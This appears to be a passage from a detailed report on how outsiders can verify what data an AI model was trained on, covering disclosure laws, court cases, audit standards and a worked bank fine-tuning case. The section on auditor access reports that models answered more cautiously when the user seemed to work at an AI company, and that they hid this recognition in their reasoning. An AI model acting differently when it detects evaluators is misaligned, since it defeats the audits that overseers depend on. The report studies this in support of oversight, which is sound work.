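Some developers have kept checkpoints and data-order files for their own use. A verifier could replay segments of training from these and look for the temporary memorisation that Choi and colleagues describe. This would be better evidence than queries alone. But without a seed tied to the data or a commitment made during training, the developer could have omitted a stage or edited the files. To get the full guarantee, the developer would have to retrain the model with recording switched on.

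## What disclosure laws and courts reveal about training data

A developer that keeps no verifiable training records may still have to describe its data publicly. California has required a written summary since January 2026, and since August 2026 the European Union has been able to fine developers that fail to publish one. In a lawsuit, a court can order a developer to let the other side search the data itself.

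### The EU summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even a free open one, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. General-purpose models are those that can perform many different tasks. According to Recital 107, part of the law's preamble, the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, while taking into account the need to protect trade secrets.

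Developers fill in a standard form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training but not documents that a chatbot looks up while answering. Models released since 2 August 2025 need a summary when they go on the market, and older models need one by 2 August 2027.

The Commission's AI Office could enforce these rules only from 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers, which include demanding documents, getting access to models for evaluation, ordering corrections and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. On 1 September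 the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests can lead to a formal investigation.

According to the European Commission's notice, the AI Office will not check whether specific content was in a developer's training data. Recital 108 also rules out a "work-by-work assessment" of the data for copyright compliance. Rights holders still have to prove in the national courts that their work was used, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out.

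Even a correctly completed form would give the *Courier*'s lawyers only a lead. It would name the newspaper's site if that site were among the developer's largest sources, but it would not list articles. It might also name some of the 39 other sites that ran the news agency story. The Commission recommends that developers answer rights holders' enquiries about sites missing from the list, but developers are free to refuse.

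### One summary compared with the form

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how a large commercial developer has filled in the form.

| Subject | What the form requires | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each dataset that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type | Text from Common Crawl, with no link |
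| Crawled websites | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Categories, such as patent repositories and government resources |
| Licensed data | Yes or no | "Other", with a note about partnerships |
| Private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description of the content | Data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| User data | The services it came from | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
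| Synthetic data | The general-purpose models that wrote it, if on the market | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages released in dated versions. Unless a developer states which version it used, a publisher cannot look up which of its pages the developer had. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most summaries left out the version and that no developer had named the websites it crawled.

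OpenAI ticked the boxes for images, audio and video but names no large public dataset for any of them. Under the 3% rule, this can be correct only if it used at least 34 public datasets of each type, because with 33 or fewer the largest must exceed 3%. That is possible, but the summary doesn't include enough information to check it.

OpenAI answers "no" when asked if it trained on users' interactions with the model, but "yes" when asked about interactions with its other products, and lists ChatGPT among them. The "no" presumably refers to GPT-6 Astra itself, which went on the market the day after the summary's date. A customer who read only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained on any conversations with its chatbots.

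The list of models that wrote synthetic data is somewhat useful to a corporate customer, because a model trained on another model's text can pick up that model's preferences even when the text never mentions them. But the form omits whether the data included the benchmark questions buyers use to compare suppliers, and what share of the data came from each source. It also omits customer data used for fine-tuning. A company that wants to know whether its own records were used to fine-tune a model must get that information by contract.

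The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the summaries using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which scores them on 242 points. The paper found only five summaries in January 2026, none from a major developer. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, along with 46 models that appear to need a summary and lack one, including several from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra's summary scored C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. One summary from Pleias, a small developer of open models, got A+ for both, and the summary for the Swiss model Apertus got A and A+.

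The form therefore allows much more informative answers than those OpenAI gave, although open developers often have less to protect. Maynard reports in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the makers of Apertus declared no commercially licensed data, no crawling of their own and no user data. Maynard also points out that no outsider confirms the answers. A good grade means that a summary is clear and appears complete, so a developer could earn one while leaving out a dataset.

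### California's law and the xAI case

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the training data for generative AI systems released to the public since 2022. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) goes through the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the data was collected, and whether it included copyrighted, licensed, personal or synthetic material. Developers don't have to list individual works. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably rely on its Unfair Competition Law to enforce it.

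OpenAI published one California disclosure for all its systems. It gives the start of data collection as about 2018, but the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives March 2013 as the start for crawled data, more than two years before the company was founded. The dates may refer to different things, such as when a page appeared and when OpenAI copied it. A publisher that began blocking OpenAI's crawler in 2023 would need to know which of these each date refers to.

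xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025 to stop California from enforcing the law against it. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment allows only if the rule closely fits a compelling purpose. It also calls the law too vague, and says that making it reveal trade secrets would amount to taking its property. Even a partial account of its sources, it told the appeals court, could show rivals which data to collect.

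California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, like other disclosures that help consumers choose, and so face a less demanding constitutional test. Its lawyers add that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute supports the state in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that the public needs to know more about how these systems are built.

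On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied the less demanding test. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* explains that the property claim failed at this stage because xAI had offered no proof of unique datasets, particular sizes or special processes that disclosure would destroy. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

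xAI's point about rivals is plausible, because the choice of data is one of the main things a developer controls. But it is an argument against detailed lists, which California says the law does not require. That defence may win the case, but it also lowers expectations of the law. If a few general descriptions are enough, an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings will learn little from them.

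### Why the data was chosen

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), Orr argues that even a detailed list of what is in a dataset does not explain why it is there, or how anyone could contest the choice. Developers do not disclose how their crawlers find and prioritise new pages, and research on crawlers has found that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards tends to turn improvised decisions into a tidy account, which conceals that the developer could have decided differently.

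Whether a list of sources is enough depends on what the reader wants to know. A novelist who wants to prove copying needs a list of the works used but doesn't need to know why they were chosen. Someone investigating why a model rates foreign names lower would learn more from the filtering rules, because a list of sources doesn't show what text the filters removed.

Developers are least likely to voluntarily publish how they curate their training data. The European Commission says it designed the EU disclosure form to keep "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential. Orr says that copyright cases have also given developers a reason to be vague, and the Law Society of Ireland warns that a summary published for Europe could expose a developer to claims in the United States.

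### Searching the data under court order

Copyright holders who sue in the United States can get much closer to the data through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors examine training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. Lawyers for *The New York Times* searched OpenAI's data on virtual machines OpenAI provided. They told the court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their work.

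Legal discovery can produce facts that no test on a model could. In June 2025, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. The evidence was the company's own files and records, which showed what it had acquired, including books it may never have used to train a model.

But the other side still has to trust that it has seen everything. In a case against Meta in September 2026, the company had disclosed only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that the idea of it using only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge's remark is not a finding that Meta withheld anything, but it shows that doubts about whether a disclosure is complete, which trouble auditors, also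 arise in court, where a judge can punish a party for hiding evidence. Most of what the lawyers see also stays confidential, so other copyright holders may learn little from it.

A publisher without such evidence may not get a court to consider training at all. The publisher Like Company sued in Hungary, claiming that Google's Gemini chatbot had used its press articles. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), a senior adviser to the EU's Court of Justice proposed that the court reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. He accepted that the chatbot had presumably looked them up to answer queries. His advice does not bind the court. Auditors therefore need to switch off web search before testing whether a model has memorised an article, because a chatbot with search can quote a page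 that was never in its training data.

### Whether weights contain copies

Two European courts ruled differently in the same month on whether a model can itself be a copy of the works it was trained on.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German society that manages music rights sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that users cause the outputs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on the main points. It compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance. The court held that the models contained the lyrics because they could be retrieved, and that this was copying under German law even though the text existed only as numerical weights. It also held that the exception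 for text and data mining did not cover such memorisation. The judgment was open to appeal.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that distributing the model in Britain meant distributing an "infringing copy". The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy of the protected work. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

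The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA had outputs that matched the lyrics, while Getty's case did not depend on showing that anyone could retrieve its photographs from the model. The experiments on books also suggest that whether a model contains a work varies from work to work, since Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of one novel and almost nothing of another. A rights holder arguing that the weights contain a particular work therefore needs evidence that the model can reproduce that work.

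### When a model counts as anonymous

Under EU privacy law, a developer whose model contains personal data needs a legal basis for keeping and using that data, and people may be able to demand that it be corrected or deleted. The law does not apply to anonymous models. Some developers had argued that models are always anonymous because their weights are only numbers.

The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected this as a general rule in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Regulators should decide case by case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

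- someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by statistical methods;
- someone obtains such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A regulator should examine how the developer selected and filtered the data, the developer's training methods and documentation, and how well the model withstood attacks, including membership inference, extraction of training text and reconstruction of records.

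This gives legal weight to membership tests, despite their weaknesses. A failed extraction attempt is also limited evidence. Suppose a developer picks 1,000 people at random from the 10 million in its training data, tries to extract their details and gets nothing. The attack could still work on as many as 0.3% of the 10 million, or 30,000 people, since a rate that high would produce no successes in about 5% of such samples. The calculation assumes that nobody will come up with a better attack.

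A developer can run better tests than an outsider, for example by planting invented personal details in its training data, and the opinion gives it a reason to do so. If a regulator cannot confirm from the developer's documents that it took effective measures, the regulator can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. But in copyright cases, the rights holder normally has to prove that the developer used the work.

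The opinion also says that companies deploying someone else's model should assess whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully to build it, in as much depth as the risks require. A published training summary would be a poor basis for this assessment, since OpenAI's says only that the company uses "advanced data filtering processes" to reduce personal information. A company could instead ask its supplier for the attack results, including how the supplier chose the people it tested and how strong the attacks were.

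## What outside auditors can check for a company

A supplier's test results and training summary are its own account of the model, and a company can hire an outside auditor to check them. The main international rules for auditing subjects other than past financial results are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It predates today's AI models, but it applies to any subject that meets its conditions.

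### What an assurance engagement requires

In an assurance engagement, the auditor writes a conclusion for people other than the one making the claim, such as a supplier's customers. Before accepting the job, the auditor must establish that:

- the criteria for judging the claim are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable;
- the people who will rely on the conclusion can see the criteria;
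- the evidence needed is likely to be obtainable.

Unless the law requires the engagement, the auditor has to decline it if a condition is missing and the client won't fix it, or if the client restricts the work so much that the auditor expects to reach no conclusion. For example, a supplier that wants assurance that its training data contained no customer records, but gives the auditor access only through a chat window, should expect the auditor to decline.

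An auditor can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion, such as "In our opinion, the fine-tuning data contained no customer records." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

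The IAASB defines this risk as the chance of reaching an inappropriate conclusion when the claim is materially false. In the AuditBench experiments, even the most successful tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. The standard's definition of reasonable assurance doesn't include a number, but few auditors would consider a 42% miss rate acceptably low.

A company can also pay for tests without getting assurance. The IAASB does not count consulting as assurance, nor "agreed-upon procedures", in which a firm carries out specified checks and the client interprets the results. For example, an evaluator's report of a model's answers to 5,000 prompts may be useful, but the buyer has to decide what those answers prove.

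### Which claims an auditor can accept

| Claim | Are the criteria clear? | Can the auditor get enough evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no hidden biases | No, because nobody can list every bias | No |
| The model cannot recite our articles | Yes, once "recite" has a definition | Only for the methods the auditor tries |
| This version recited none of 1,000 named articles in a specified test | Yes | Yes, by repeating the test |
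| The base model never trained on our records | Yes, once "record" has a definition | Only with complete training records |
| Every fine-tuning run since March used only approved files | Yes | Yes, from logs and tests of controls |

Auditors usually can't verify broad claims about a model's contents because they can't test every possible prompt. They can verify a claim about a particular test, but the conclusion then covers only that test and that version of the model. Claims about a company's process are easier to audit because the company can set a rule, record what its staff do, and let an auditor compare the records with the rule.

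For reasonable assurance, the auditor has to do more than ask staff whether a control exists. The auditor must also test whether the control works when other evidence would not be enough, which is usually the case for claims that data is absent. To check that training runs can open only approved files, an auditor could try to start a run with an unapproved file. The auditor could also compare the logs with the bill for computing time. If the company paid for 900 hours and its logged runs account for 700, it may have left a run out of the logs.

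Auditors often test a sample. Suppose a company handled 400 deletion requests and the auditor checks 60 at random. If the company had mishandled 20, the sample would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. A sample with no errors is therefore good evidence that the process usually works, but weak evidence about any one customer, since a single mishandled request would probably not be in the sample. The auditor has to decide in advance how large an error counts as material, and for a customer who has withdrawn her data, one surviving record may be enough.

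Few accountants can judge a membership test or a training log. The IAASB lets them use outside experts but requires them to evaluate each expert's competence, work and objectivity, including any interests that might bias the expert. Its amendments on using such experts (IAASB, 2026) apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### Certificates and bank guidance

Some suppliers offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to run its AI work. The controls in the standard's annex include a documented process for recording where data came from.

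The certifier checks whether the management system meets the standard and whether staff follow it. It doesn't search the training data for a customer's records or certify that a model is unbiased. The organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers, so a buyer should check that they include the work of the team that trained the model.

American banks have more specific guidance on suppliers' models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The regulators acknowledge that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. The bank or an outside party should validate the model, normally before it is first used. The bank should then monitor the model's results. If the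 supplier customises the model, the bank should document and evaluate the changes.

However, the guidance excludes generative AI, including language models that write text. It also sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) groups supplier risk with testing, documentation and internal audit as sources of assurance. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists topics a bank may consider, including where data came from, how long to keep it and how to delete it. The framework sets no requirements for banks either.

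Under guidance that regulators proposed in September, a bank would remain liable for its suppliers' actions in regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A bank that needs evidence about a supplier's language model therefore has to negotiate for it.

### How much access an auditor needs

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them query the system. This access provides evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model and exposes less of the developer's technology than other kinds of access. Cen and Alur also say that query results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

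In August 2026, the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. An auditor should therefore make test queries look like those of ordinary customers.

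Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors should have access to a model's weights and to information about how the developer built it. With the weights, auditors can mount stronger attacks and examine the model's internal activity. They can also fine-tune a copy, as Diakopoulos suggests, to check whether further training would undermine the model's safeguards.

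These positions are compatible, since Cen and Alur describe a minimum and leave open when auditors need more. The access a company should request depends on the claim it wants to check. On AuditBench, access to the weights often added little to well-designed queries, and it cannot show that a document was absent from the training data. A company with limited bargaining power and a question about its records should therefore ask for training data and logs before weights.

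Developers may limit access because a leaked copy of the weights would let others run the model, and because training data may contain trade secrets or personal information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. This could help auditors review policies or incident reports, but it would be a poor way to verify that something is absent from the material, because the auditors would have to trust that the AI had been given all of it.

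In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to what the companies' own risk teams have. The evaluators could publish their findings, but Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, though not findings that were merely unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose.

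Chiodo's objection seems overstated for a published report, because an auditor can leave out a trade secret and still give a sound conclusion. The objection is much more convincing if the developer can also hide what the auditor was unable to examine, because readers need to know about those gaps to judge the conclusion.

#### Levels of assurance for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the most capable models and their developers. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the organisation.

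| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice | Recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information and less reliance on company statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Greater confidence than level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

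The scale would help buyers because "audited" can mean almost anything. But the level that would rule out deception isn't available, and it matters most for claims that a model wasn't trained on certain data, since a developer could withhold a dataset from the auditor. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from greater demand for audits. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but buyers should want evidence that higher levels catch more false claims.

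Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions remain valid, and that the conclusions expire when those conditions change. A supplier might update a model a week after an audit, so a company needs to know which version the audit covered.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering making it binding. The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December:

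| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The auditors' task is "to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and stop the models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

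Auditors cannot yet assess a claim of "model safety" under the IAASB's rules. The companies have to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start without settled criteria. They could begin by helping to define what to measure, but that would be consulting rather than auditing. The published commitments also don't mention training data, so a bank or newspaper should not expect these audits to resolve questions about its own records.

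It is also unclear whether auditors can keep up with the technology. Krywko reports that the field has no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and that auditors given a million documents but no access to staff would get nothing done. But Lilian Edwards, a law professor, warned that embedding auditors in companies, as Amodei proposes, would lead to "cultural capture".

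### A worked case: one customer's records

Suppose a bank licenses a language model and fine-tunes it with LoRA on 60,000 customer conversations so it can draft replies. A customer who appears in 12 of them then withdraws her records, and the bank has to show that those records no longer affect the model.

#### Choosing a claim

No test of the finished model can show that the records have no effect, so the bank should instead claim that the weights now in use came from a named base model and a named fine-tuning run, and that this run used none of the records on a list.

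Under these criteria, the list should include copies and summaries of the 12 conversations, and any conversation in which her husband discusses their joint account. It should also include any training examples that the old fine-tuned model wrote, because of the risk of subliminal learning.

#### What the bank can show

The bank's logs should record the version of the data each run used, the examples in each step, the random seed and the settings. An auditor can search the data for the customer's name, account number and longer passages from her conversations. Replaying a sample of steps would help confirm that the logs match the actual training.

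The bank then discards the old LoRA correction, which could retain some effect of her records, and repeats the fine-tuning from the base model without the listed records. It also needs to check how it chose its settings, because her data could still have a slight effect if engineers picked the learning rate by testing the model on her conversations.

Retraining for every withdrawal might be expensive, so the bank could handle a month's requests together. The old model would stay in use until then, and the bank would have to state in its claim the date the new model replaced it.

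An auditor can use marker texts to test whether the deletion process works. Before fine-tuning, the auditor creates 40 fictional customers and puts a different random code in each one's conversations. For each code, the auditor sets aside 999 similar codes that nobody uses. After the first fine-tuning run, the auditor picks 20 of these customers at random and submits withdrawal requests for them through the normal channel. The engineers shouldn't know which customers are fictional, or they might handle those requests more carefully.

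Once the bank has retrained the model, the auditor measures its loss on all the codes. The codes of the 20 remaining customers should have clearly lower loss than their unused alternatives, which would show that the test can detect training on a code. If the removal process worked, the codes of the 20 withdrawn customers should show no such difference, and the chance that any of them has the lowest loss in its group of 1,000 is about 2%. If the remaining customers' codes don't have clearly lower loss either, the model hasn't learned them well enough for the test to work, and the auditor would need to repeat them more often in the training data.

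This tests the process but doesn't confirm that the real customer's 12 conversations were removed. To check that, the auditor has to rely on the logs and the search of the data.

Finally, the auditor checks that customers' queries go to the new weights and that the bank has deleted the old ones, including backups. The auditor should also search any documents the assistant can look up, because it could still quote her file from them.

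#### What the bank must take on trust

The bank cannot tell what data the supplier used to train the base model. That data might have included the customer's details from a public web page or a leaked database. The supplier might also have kept the bank's prompts or uploaded files and trained a later model on them. Querying the base model about her might reveal that it learned her details, but finding nothing would be only weak evidence that it hadn't.

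If the fine-tuning runs on the supplier's computers, the bank may also depend on the supplier for the logs, the deletion of old weights and the identity of the base model. With an open-weight model, the bank could do the fine-tuning itself and keep all these records, but it still might not know what data the base model was trained on.

The bank could close much of this gap through its contract:

| Contract term | Record or access it provides | Question it helps to answer |
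|---|---|---|
| The supplier identifies the base model and keeps it available | A hash of the weights and notice of any change | Can the bank retrain from the same starting point? |
| The supplier logs each fine-tuning run | Data order, random seed, settings, software and hardware | Which records did the run use? |
| The supplier does not train other models on the bank's data | Logs of every program that opened the data | Did the records enter another model? |
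| The supplier deletes old weights and data by a fixed date | A dated list that covers backups | Does an old copy remain? |
| The interface returns token probabilities | Losses on the marker codes | Did the deletion process work? |
| The supplier searches its training data on request | The search method, the stages covered and any matches | Were the customer's details in the base model's data? |
| The supplier commits to its data before training future base models | A dated cryptographic commitment | Has it changed the data since? |
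| The bank's auditor can inspect the supplier's systems | Access to logs, weights and staff | Are the other records accurate and complete? |

The last term matters most, because without it the others only give the bank more statements from the supplier. A supplier with thousands of customers may refuse to admit an auditor for each one and offer a report from its own auditor instead. Under the IAASB's rules, the bank's auditor can use that work only if it was involved enough to take responsibility for the overall conclusion. The contract should therefore give the two auditors the right to discuss the work and share evidence.

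If the supplier trained the base model before the contract and kept no verifiable records, the bank cannot obtain them through these terms. The auditor could still give reasonable assurance that the bank's latest fine-tuning run did not use the withdrawn records. The report would have to state that this conclusion does not cover the base model's training data, and the bank should tell the customer the same.
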